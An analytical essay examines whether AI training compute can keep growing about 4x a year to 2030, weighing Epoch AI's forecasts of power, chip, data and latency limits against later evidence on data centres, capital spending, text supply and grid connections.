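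The growth since 2020 therefore bears out the direction of the forecast, but not its numbers or its date. It can't make the estimate for 1998 correct, because that estimate covered equipment already in use. Mills now directs the National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA), which expects AI to need a large expansion of American power supply. NCEA's *The Rise of AI* describes the years before the AI boom, when computers were supposed to reach half of US electricity use, as a "two-decade interregnum" of flat growth in the electricity sector.

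## Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of four limits, and the part played by money and waiting times

Huber and Mills considered one input, electricity, and most of the Internet forecasters also looked at one input at a time. In August 2024, Epoch AI looked at four together. It asked whether the computation used in the largest training runs could keep growing about 4x a year until 2030. Few technologies have grown that fast for long. Mobile phone adoption, for example, grew about 2x a year at its peak in the 1980s. Epoch AI concluded that the growth could probably continue, and that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Training GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2, from 2019.

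### Taking the lowest of four limits

For each of the four inputs, Epoch AI estimated how much one company could obtain by 2030 and the largest training run this would support if the other inputs were plentiful. The smallest of the four runs is the forecast, because its input runs out first. The fourth input is time, which matters because chips take a moment to pass results to each other. These delays (*latency*) limit how much training fits into a few months.

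| Input | Largest run in 2030, in FLOP (80% range) | Years of 4x growth from one end of the range to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 3.3 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 2.8 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 5.9 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 2.5 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second, but the ranking isn't firm. The ranges for power and chips overlap for much of their length, and the data range starts lower than the chip range. Epoch AI also thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and has added 100 gigawatts before. Money and a few years' notice could therefore raise the power limit.

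The highest estimate for power is a hundred times the lowest, but at 4x a year, training compute would grow that much in roughly 3.3 years. Even the lowest figure in the table is 1,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

The largest runs of 2024 took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six years of growth at 4x a year turns that into 2 × 10^29. The trend therefore predicts a run in 2030 about as large as the largest feasible one. Optimists could quote the forecast as showing that growth will continue for the rest of the decade, and pessimists could quote the same result as showing that growth will run into a shortage of power at the end of it.

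The lowest of several uncertain limits is also likely to be lower than their central estimates suggest. If power and chips each have an even chance of supporting a training run of a certain size, and the two are unrelated, there is only a one-in-four chance that both will support it. Epoch AI's model assumes a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power supply and growth in chip production, on the reasoning that an industry investing heavily in one will invest heavily in the other. If the two limits themselves had that correlation, the chance that both would support the run would rise to about one in three.

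Several of the Internet forecasts had compared growing demand with a fixed supply. Epoch AI let supply grow, but it counted only the growth in power that utilities and independent analysts already forecast, and it based its chip estimates mainly on manufacturers' plans and recent growth rates. It left AI-generated text out of the data supply because the evidence on its usefulness was mixed. Under this approach, a forecaster can't assume that a shortage will resolve itself, and other people can check the figures.

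The rule also makes the forecast cautious, since a utility plans for the demand it expects, which may be far less than it could supply. Epoch AI gives the example of Georgia Power, which raised its estimate of the extra electricity it would need 17-fold in 18 months because of new data centres and factories. The earlier estimate had underestimated demand, but it would have looked like a limit on supply. Plans can also overstate future supply, because builders often finish late.

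### The forecast after two years

By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training computation had grown 5x a year since 2020, with an interval of 4x to 6x. That is slightly faster than the 4x a year in its forecast, but it is limited support because most of the period came before the forecast was published in August 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also says that data on the leading companies' unpublished models have been limited since early 2025.

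The largest run on record, for Grok 4, took ten times as much computation as the largest runs of 2024. When xAI released the model in July 2025, a run on the 4x-a-year trend would have used slightly under 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26. A year later Epoch AI knew of nothing larger, although the trend had by then reached about 7 × 10^26. It's more likely that companies stopped publishing these figures than that growth slowed. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 400 times the size of Grok 4's. If the largest runs grew 4x a year from July 2025, a developer would reach that size in late 2029.

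Data centres are harder to hide than training runs, and Epoch AI estimates their capacity from satellite images, permits and company announcements. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3x a year, since August 2024, around the time xAI opened its Colossus site in Memphis with 100,000 H100s. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all held the record since then, and in November 2026 it belonged to xAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The trend rests on only ten records, and when Epoch AI repeated the calculation with random errors added to the data, most results fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year. Training runs are also getting 1.4x longer each year, so if the largest site grows 3.3x a year, the largest run could grow about 4.6x, which is close to the measured trend for training runs.

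In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that 16 million H100s, running for six months at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, would perform 2 × 10^29 FLOP. By the same arithmetic, Colossus 2 could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in six months. That is the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the largest training run that power would allow in 2030. xAI could reach it by mid-2027 if it devoted the whole site to one run, though it probably won't, since it shares the site with other companies, including Anthropic. Even so, the most pessimistic figure in the forecast now looks too low.

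The record may not rise much before the second half of 2027, because Epoch AI found no project that would greatly exceed Colossus 2 before then. It expects two sites of about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Meta's Hyperion, to bring the record back to the trend by early 2028. Little growth in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that scaling had reached a limit.

The central claim is about what will be *feasible* by 2030, so it can't be scored before then, and perhaps not even then. If nobody trains a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP, Epoch AI could still be right, because developers may have been able to do it but unwilling to pay. Nemertes' forecast of how much people would download over unlimited connections had the same weakness. Epoch AI estimated that the chips and buildings for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it did at least say that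 its forecast didn't cover whether anyone would spend that much.

### Bigger projects take longer

In 2025 Epoch AI examined investment and was more pessimistic, concluding that the growth of computing would probably slow soon. Nobody knows how much a model trained with a thousand times more computation would earn, so investors are unlikely to pay for it all at once. They will pay for a smaller step, perhaps tenfold, and see how much the resulting products earn before paying for the next. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

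Each step also takes longer than the last, because a company that outgrows the supply of rented chips has to buy its own, then build data centers for them, and eventually pay for the factories that make them.

| What the company has to do | Its investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
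| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Between the first row and the last, investment grows 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four or five years, so each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. If a company's need for chips grows 4x a year and a factory takes four and a half years to build, the company has to commit to the factory when it needs only about one five-hundredth of the chips it will need when the factory is finished.

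Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which then had more than $15 billion worth of computing, growing 2.2x a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The longer lead times moved that date to about 2035. A trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases from $15 billion, so adding one year for each would delay the cluster by less than two years. The delay is about five years because Epoch AI lets the waits accumulate. Investors who wait to see the returns on one project start the next one later, and that one takes longer too.

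The date therefore depends heavily on whether investors wait. It also depends on how much each tenfold step adds to the lead time, which Epoch AI states inconsistently. It gives a year through most of the article, but when it discusses the uncertainties it starts from eight months and says that four months is plausible.

Its own counter-example is Colossus. xAI built the site in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes one to two years. The table shows how long projects usually take, and a company in enough of a hurry can sometimes do much better. Hyperion may be another example. In 2025 Epoch AI expected it in late 2029 or 2030, but its November 2026 figures have the site reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. (The two dates may refer to different stages of construction.)

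Companies can also avoid the wait by using another company's data centre. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. In the table, renting stops being enough at $30 million, but Anthropic could spend hundreds of times more because a competitor was willing to give up a site it had already built. The deal reallocated existing computing capacity without adding to the world's supply. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% that year, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause.

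Spending hasn't slowed as predicted so far. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That is faster than the 2.2x annual growth that Epoch AI expected to decline. This is evidence against the argument but doesn't refute it, because much of the capacity that came into use in 2026 must have been under construction when Epoch AI was writing. Epoch AI also said that companies could keep training computation growing 5x a year for another year or two by diverting computing from other work.

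### Who pays for it

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Until recently they could pay for it out of their operating cash flow, the cash left from running their businesses before any investment. But Epoch AI found that their capital spending, mostly on data centres and chips, grew about 70% a year from 2023 to early 2026, while their operating cash flow grew about 23% a year. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

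If spending grows by a factor of 1.70 a year and income by 1.23, a year after the two are equal the companies would be spending about 38% more than they took in (1.70 / 1.23 ≈ 1.38).

The date turned out to be about right. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, compared the companies' third-quarter accounts. Amazon's spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $33.5 billion, Alphabet's (Google's parent) by $9.1 billion and Meta's by $2.1 billion, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Together the four were about $26 billion short, although they don't all define the figure the same way. Alphabet's spending exceeded its operating cash flow two quarters earlier than its own trend suggested, and Meta's did so four quarters earlier. Alphabet had just paid a European fine of $5.2 billion, but it would still have been short without it.

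Companies kept building despite this. Between January and July 2026, analysts raised their forecast of the year's capital spending on AI from about $485 billion to $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the third-quarter total for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion, up 84% in a year. Microsoft had the money to spend, and cut its plans for 2026 by $5 billion only because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity.

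A company whose investments exceed its cash flow can spend its savings, borrow or sell shares. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. All five companies were still profitable. But lenders and shareholders can refuse to fund investments that managers could have chosen to make with the company's own cash. 王 cites the rating agency S&P, which expects six of the largest builders to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. If investors lose patience before then, growth could slow even without a shortage of chips or power.

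The telecoms companies of the late 1990s also borrowed to build ahead of demand, but the cloud companies have better evidence of demand because their customers are already paying. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was 39% higher than a year earlier at Amazon's cloud business, 48% higher at Microsoft's and 103% higher at Google's. Some of that revenue comes from AI developers spending investors' money, so it isn't entirely independent evidence that AI is profitable.

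But the developers' own sales have grown very fast. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Its spending on computing was expected to double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. In 2024 Epoch AI had suggested that investors might be convinced if a model like GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. Anthropic's sales later ran well above that rate, though they came from all its models rather than one.

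How much growth does all this money buy? Capital spending grows about 1.7x a year, and Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49x more performance each year. Multiplying the two gives

1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5

which matches the measured growth in the computing power of new AI chips. Training computation has grown about twice as fast because developers have also made their runs longer and devoted a larger share of the world's chips to them. Neither can continue indefinitely. After that, 4x growth would require capital spending to grow by 4 / 1.49, or about 2.7x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of what the whole world now produces in a year. Epoch AI considers growth on that scale possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

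A shortage of money would probably slow the growth of computing rather than stop it. If capital spending kept growing 70% a year, computing could still grow about 2.5x a year. At that rate, a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would come six and a half years after Grok 4's, in early 2032, instead of a little over four years after it, in late 2029. Even if spending stopped growing, companies would keep adding chips every year.

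### Slowing down by choice

Developers can also choose to delay training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic, which he runs, had delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its *alignment*, roughly how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no security or safety incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

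At 5x a year, training computation grows by about 20% in six weeks, far less than the uncertainty in any of Epoch AI's four limits. But Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

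If governments did agree to one, the largest training runs might stop growing long before power or chips ran short, and nobody would find out whether the physical forecast was right. The Internet forecasters hardly had to consider this. AOL stopped advertising for new customers in February 1997, but only because its network was already full. If training runs level off in the next few years, observers will have to check the inputs before concluding that one of them ran out. A scarce input should get more expensive and take longer to obtain. Chips and power should become easier to get if developers are holding back by choice.

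## Data: will AI run out of text to learn from?

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference of AI researchers that the field had reached "peak data", because computing power keeps growing but there is only one Internet. Six months earlier, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI had compared the hunt for text to a "literal gold rush" in Fortune (2024). The comparison is a little misleading because any number of training runs can use the same web page, whereas a miner can dig up a nugget only once and two networks can't hold the same IPv4 address. Text "runs out" when the largest training run already uses all of it, so the next one has nothing new to add.

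### Four more years

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the amount of text in the world. The largest dataset then held about 2 trillion words, and datasets were doubling in size every 16 months. The paper estimated that there were 9 trillion words (range 4.6 to 17 trillion) of high-quality text, meaning books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and web pages that readers had found useful. It projected that datasets would match this stock between 2023 and 2027, probably before 2026, and that text of any quality would run out between 2030 and 2050.

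In 2024 the team published a revised forecast of when AI training would use up all public text written by humans. The median date was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, gives two reasons for the change. Researchers had found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages could outperform those trained on curated books and papers, which multiplied the estimate of usable text by five. They had also found that a model could read the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. The earlier estimate of nine trillion words is about 12 trillion tokens, so these findings raise it to between 120 and 300 trillion tokens. The published estimate is 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

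The stock had grown about 25-fold, but the median date moved by only four years, from 2024 to 2028. It would have moved by six years if datasets had kept growing at the old rate, but they had grown more than fivefold in under two years, to the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.

The 2022 forecast went wrong in much the same way as the forecasts about class B address blocks. By spring 2025, Alibaba had trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, three times the supposed stock of high-quality text. Developers passed the limit without much trouble because they had stopped relying on the kind of text that was running short.

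### Thirty times the data

Epoch AI's forecast of August 2024 used slightly different figures. Epoch AI compared the 15 trillion tokens in the largest known datasets with about 500 trillion on the indexed web, the part that search engines can find, after removing duplicates. That is roughly 30 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 30 times the text also makes the model 30 times larger, so the text supports

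30 × 30 = 900

times the compute, or a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. At 4x a year, growth of 900x takes ln 900 / ln 4, or about five years.

Doubling the stock of text quadruples the compute it can support, which delays the date when text runs out by one year. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the stock was 100 trillion tokens, counting only existing collections of web pages, and its highest was 3,000 trillion, including private data. The highest estimate is thirty times the lowest, but the resulting dates are less than five years apart. The same arithmetic can be used to work out how long each way of enlarging the supply would delay that date.

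| Addition to the supply | Data | Largest run | Time gained at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million people writing for a year | 1.2x | 1.4x | 3 months |
| Growth of the web by 2030 | 1.5x | 2.3x | 7 months |
| Images and video on the Internet | 1.9x | 3.5x | 11 months |
| Social media and private messages | 3x | 9x | 19 months |
| Reading all the text 4 times | 3.7x | 14x | 23 months |
| Reading all the text 16 times | 10.5x | 110x | 41 months |

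### Sparse models want more text

These forecasts assume 20 tokens per parameter. Vladimir Nesov argued in *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay from spring 2025, that the best ratio for current models is much higher. Many leading models are *sparse*, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does. Nesov cited measurements showing that a model using one parameter in 32 needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter, to make the best use of its compute, as a model that uses them all. Meta had also found that 40 tokens per parameter, rather than 20, was best for its largest Llama 3 model. Multiplying 40 by six gives 240 tokens per active parameter, and 6ND becomes

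C = D^2/40

The same text now supports only a twelfth of the compute that the Chinchilla rule allows, which brings the shortage forward by 1.8 years. Nesov expected training runs of 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026, which would ideally use 400 trillion tokens. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would ideally use 1,400 trillion. A developer could reach that total by training on the same 100 trillion tokens 14 times, but Nesov doubted that this would work well.

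Models have become sparser since then. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes one that divides many of its parameters into 896 groups, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. But a developer short of text can still train a larger model on the same text. Epoch AI estimated that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could allow up to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. If compute grows 4x a year, a hundredfold increase would take more than three years.

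### Reading the same text again

One pass through the training data is called an *epoch*. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what extra passes are worth. One of their largest models, with 8.7 billion parameters, read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an equally large model that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted the formula

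D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is about 15. D' is the amount of fresh text that would have worked equally well. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times and 40 passes are worth 14.9 times. No number of passes can be worth more than 16 times.

Too many passes over the same text can make a model worse, which the formula doesn't account for. Some of the team's models got worse partway through 44 passes. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) attributes such declines to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training text instead of patterns that hold elsewhere.

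All these experiments used less than a trillion tokens. A commenter on Nesov's essay suspected that a dataset of 40 trillion tokens already contains the same ideas many times over, so extra passes would lose their value sooner. That is plausible, and these experiments are too small to rule it out. Nesov replied that the alternative to repeating good text may be training on worse text. In one of Muennighoff and colleagues' tests, training twice on the half of a dataset most like Wikipedia worked better than training once on all of it.

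Researchers are also finding ways for models to learn more from each pass through the same text. *Diffusion language models* learn by filling in words hidden at random, so they have different words to fill in on each pass. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that they make better use of repeated text than ordinary models, which always predict the next token. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random hiding to the training of ordinary models and estimated that it helped as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. By the arithmetic above, that would delay a shortage of text by four or five months.

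Repeating data can even work better than adding new data in later stages of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found this when training models on long worked solutions, where repeating a small set of examples beat adding more.

### Pictures, private messages and paid writers

The Internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI assumed that an efficient model could represent each image or second of video in 22 tokens, which gives 440 trillion tokens, slightly less than the Internet's text. It suggested that adding these tokens would allow training runs ten times larger, but that would require the data to triple. By Epoch AI's own figures, the data would not quite double, so training runs could be about 3.5 times larger.

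Tokens from different media also aren't equivalent. One model cited by Epoch AI used 1,024 tokens per image, and at that rate the same images would come to about 10,000 trillion tokens without containing any more information. Video is harder to learn from by predicting what comes next, as models do with text. A model predicting the next token has perhaps 65,000 options, while there are vastly more possible next frames.

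A developer short of text needs to know whether training on images improves a model's language. In 2024, Epoch AI found too little research to be confident that it would. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that abilities carry over in the other direction, from text to images. After joint training on text and images, further training on text alone was enough to bring out visual reasoning, and adding examples designed by humans for visual tasks made the model generalise less well.

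Private text is more abundant. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens. Adding both to the web's text would triple the supply, even using a high estimate for the web. But using people's messages would gravely violate their privacy, much of the text is of poor quality, and competing companies control it, so no developer is likely to get it all.

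Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. That sum is now conceivable given current spending on AI, but it would be a very poor use of money because the text would postpone a shortage by only three months.

### Websites that refuse

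Developers collect web text with *crawlers*, programs that download web pages. Publishers can post a request not to be crawled, block crawlers, or sue the companies that run them. If publishers closed off half of the web's text, the largest training run the remaining text could support would be a quarter as large, and the shortage would arrive a year earlier.

Epoch AI doubted that copyright would greatly reduce the amount of text available for training. Individual writers struggle to prove that a company used their work, and few can afford a lawsuit. Big publishers can sue, but they can also sell licences, and OpenAI has signed agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, Time and Vox Media. Developers that can pay can still get the text, but at a higher price, much as buyers could still get IPv4 addresses on the market.

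The effect on quality may be greater, because the owners of books and reputable news are the most likely to defend their texts. Restrictions could also affect many smaller developers at once if they rely on the same public collections. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from Nvidia's Nemotron collection.

### Text written by models

A developer can also have one model write text for another, which produces *synthetic data*. Epoch AI worked out roughly what this would cost. Suppose the new model has N parameters and will train on D tokens, and the model that writes them took a tenth as much compute to train. By the Chinchilla rule, the older model has N/√10 parameters. To write as well as the new model should, it has to reason step by step, which makes each token about ten times as expensive. Writing the dataset then takes

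2 × (N/√10) × 10 × D ≈ 6.3ND

which is close to the 6ND needed to train the new model. Synthetic data would therefore roughly double the cost of a run, the equivalent of losing six months of growth. Epoch AI called this very speculative, because nobody had shown that it worked for training a leading model from the start.

Training on synthetic text is now common, at least among developers who publish their methods. *Kimi K2* (2025) used it to get more out of scarce high-quality text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open-source models, most of which were trained on 22 trillion tokens. The developers put the amount of synthetic text at about 10 trillion tokens. That text includes reasoning on 250 million maths problems and 259 million programming tasks.

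Epoch AI had expected synthetic data to work best where a program could check the results, as in maths and code. The K2-Horizon team mostly didn't check results, arguing that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens and that throwing it away would make the data less varied. Their main difficulty was keeping the data varied, because synthetic text "easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns" at this scale. They systematically varied the instructions, based some of the writing on real documents, and tested for repetition by compressing the text, since repetitive text shrinks more.

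After further training, the largest K2-Horizon model scored higher than four comparable open models on a 2026 maths contest, but lower than all four on a broad test of general knowledge. This is consistent with synthetic text teaching methods better than facts, although the models differ in other ways too.

The best-known objection to synthetic data is *model collapse*. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and a model that reproduces that frequency writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). In that case the successor never learns it and can't pass it on. After enough generations the rare material is gone, and the output becomes uniform and unrealistic.

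This example depends on each model learning only from the previous model's output. If the original documents stay in the training data, the fact can't disappear. Villalobos and colleagues cite studies in which mixing human and synthetic text, or making the synthetic text more diverse, reduced the damage. The risk of model collapse is therefore a good reason to keep human text in the training data, but it is only weak evidence that synthetic text will fail.

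Developers also have to watch for synthetic text that they collect unintentionally. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, and some of this text ends up on the web. *DeepSeek-V4* describes filtering out mass-produced pages to reduce the risk of model collapse. The web's growth by 2030 may therefore be worth less than the seven months in the table.

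### Practice instead of reading

Reinforcement learning relies more on problems than on text. A model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model produces its own training material, so the supply grows with the compute used to generate it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to match or beat the best human players at board games without studying any human games.

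Nesov doubted in 2025 that this would work as well for language models. He cited an experiment in which trained models did better than the original models when both had only a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggested that training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable, in which case the text a model had learned from would still limit what it could do. But the experiment covered only 150 to 450 training steps, and Nesov acknowledged that training with much more compute might create new abilities, as it had for AlphaZero.

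Developers have since applied the method more widely. *Kimi K2* describes reinforcement learning in which the model acts in real and simulated environments, and *Kimi K3* extends it to general tasks. The method still depends on being able to judge the result. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a novel is good. And if a model never solves a problem, it has no successful attempts to learn from.

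### Is text scarce yet?

The largest dataset of known size is still the 40 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 4 Scout in 2025. DeepSeek used 33 trillion in 2026. To get from 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 300 trillion in 2028, datasets would have to grow about 2.1x a year and reach roughly 100 trillion by late 2026. The published figures stopped growing well short of that. This is consistent with peak data, but the companies with the most compute rarely publish the size of their datasets.

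*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) agrees with Sutskever that data is the true limiting factor, because web text grows roughly linearly while compute grows exponentially and is "effectively unbounded". The limits on power and chips that Epoch AI describes make it hard to accept that compute is effectively unbounded.

DeepSeek used 670 tokens per active parameter and doesn't appear to have been short of text. Even at Nesov's ratio of 240, its 33 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, almost three times the compute it actually used.

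Companies with larger training runs are closer to running out of text. If all of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP had gone into learning from text, the Chinchilla rule would call for 41 trillion tokens, about as many as the largest known dataset contains. Nesov's ratio would call for 141 trillion, or 35 trillion read four times. The biggest developers may therefore already be repeating text or generating their own, but training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on new text.

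Epoch AI noted in 2024 that developers spent far more on computing than on data, and expected that pattern to reverse if data became the bottleneck. In 2026 developers were still bidding up the price of chips, so the amount of text is probably not the bottleneck yet. Its quality still matters a great deal. The K2-Horizon team got their largest gains from new and varied data, most of which they had to make themselves.

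## Power: can AI get enough electricity in time?

Epoch AI expected electricity to run short before chips, data or time, because power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Its estimate of the power needed in 2030 starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment bring the total to 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 megawatts (MW) for the whole cluster.

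A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but it wouldn't need 5,000 times the power. Epoch AI expected chips to perform four times as many operations per watt by 2030. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would save another factor of two, and training for three times as long would spread the work over more days. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need

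27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5,600 MW

or about 6 gigawatts (GW), some 200 times what Llama 3.1 needed. The largest power station in the US, the Grand Coulee Dam, can produce 6.8 GW.

Developers can switch to 8-bit arithmetic only once, and they can't keep making runs longer. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, therefore assumed that runs would lengthen by only 10 to 20% a year. It also assumed that training computation would grow 4.2x a year and hardware efficiency 33 to 52%. The power needed for the largest run would then grow each year by a factor of between

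4.2 / (1.52 × 1.20) ≈ 2.3 and 4.2 / (1.33 × 1.10) ≈ 2.9

compared with 2.2 since 2018. The largest runs of 2025 drew 100 to 150 MW. EPRI expected 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025), an essay from that December, gives a range of 4 to 16 GW for 2030. At these growth rates, the two ends of the range are less than two years apart.

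So far, growth has been at the low end. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power at a single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of 2.3x a year. Computing capacity at the largest site has grown 3.3x a year over roughly the same period. The difference matches the 40% annual improvement in hardware efficiency. Meta expects to open a 1.7 GW site by early 2028. Two more years of growth at 2.3x a year would then bring the record to about 9 GW.

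AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. In 2024, Epoch AI expected *American* AI data centres to reach 30 GW in 2030, based on growth rates that utilities and analysts considered achievable. Worldwide capacity reached that level within 18 months of the forecast, and a large share of it is in the United States. Even present use is uncertain. EPRI estimated American AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025, which is hard to reconcile with 30 GW worldwide a few months later. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that AI uses a few percent of American electricity, less than lighting, but says that American AI data centres could demand 100 GW by 2030.

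### Three kinds of shortage

A company that complains of a power shortage may mean that there are too few power stations, that it can't connect to the grid, or that it can't buy the equipment.

The case for a shortage of power stations often rests on growth rates. Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, cites the insurance broker Howden's finding that power to American data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown 2%. But data centres took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth uses about 1% of the grid's capacity a year, half of what the grid adds. If both rates continued, data centres would need all of the grid's growth by about 2030.

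Some regions will run short earlier. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that the Texas grid operator forecasts a shortage in summer 2028. In 2025 PJM, the largest American grid operator, couldn't buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand. But the body that monitors the reliability of North America's grids found no high-risk regions for summer 2026, though analysts called this a reprieve (Larson, *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question*, 2026).

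A country can also have plenty of electricity that data centres can't reach. In Texas, 42% of capacity sat unused for half of 2024. Suppose a region's power stations can supply 100 GW, and demand averages 60 GW but reaches 95 GW on a few hot afternoons. The region could power data centres needing another 10 GW for most of the year, but it would be 5 GW short on those afternoons. Engineers plan for the worst afternoon, so they require new plants or lines before they connect the data centres. Even if the region has power to spare, the lines to a particular site may be full.

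Before connecting anything large, a grid operator simulates its effect on the network at peak demand and works out which parts need upgrading. The operator studies requests in the order they arrive and charges little for them, so developers file speculative requests or ask to connect the same project in several places. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of later requests, because those studies assumed upgrades that will no longer be built.

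The length of the queue is therefore a poor measure of demand. In October 2025, data centres were asking for 143.5 GW in Texas. By April 2026 they were asking for about 357 GW, more than four times the state's record demand for all purposes. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, consider 311 GW of the demand in the Texas queue to be phantom. (They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data on these projects.)

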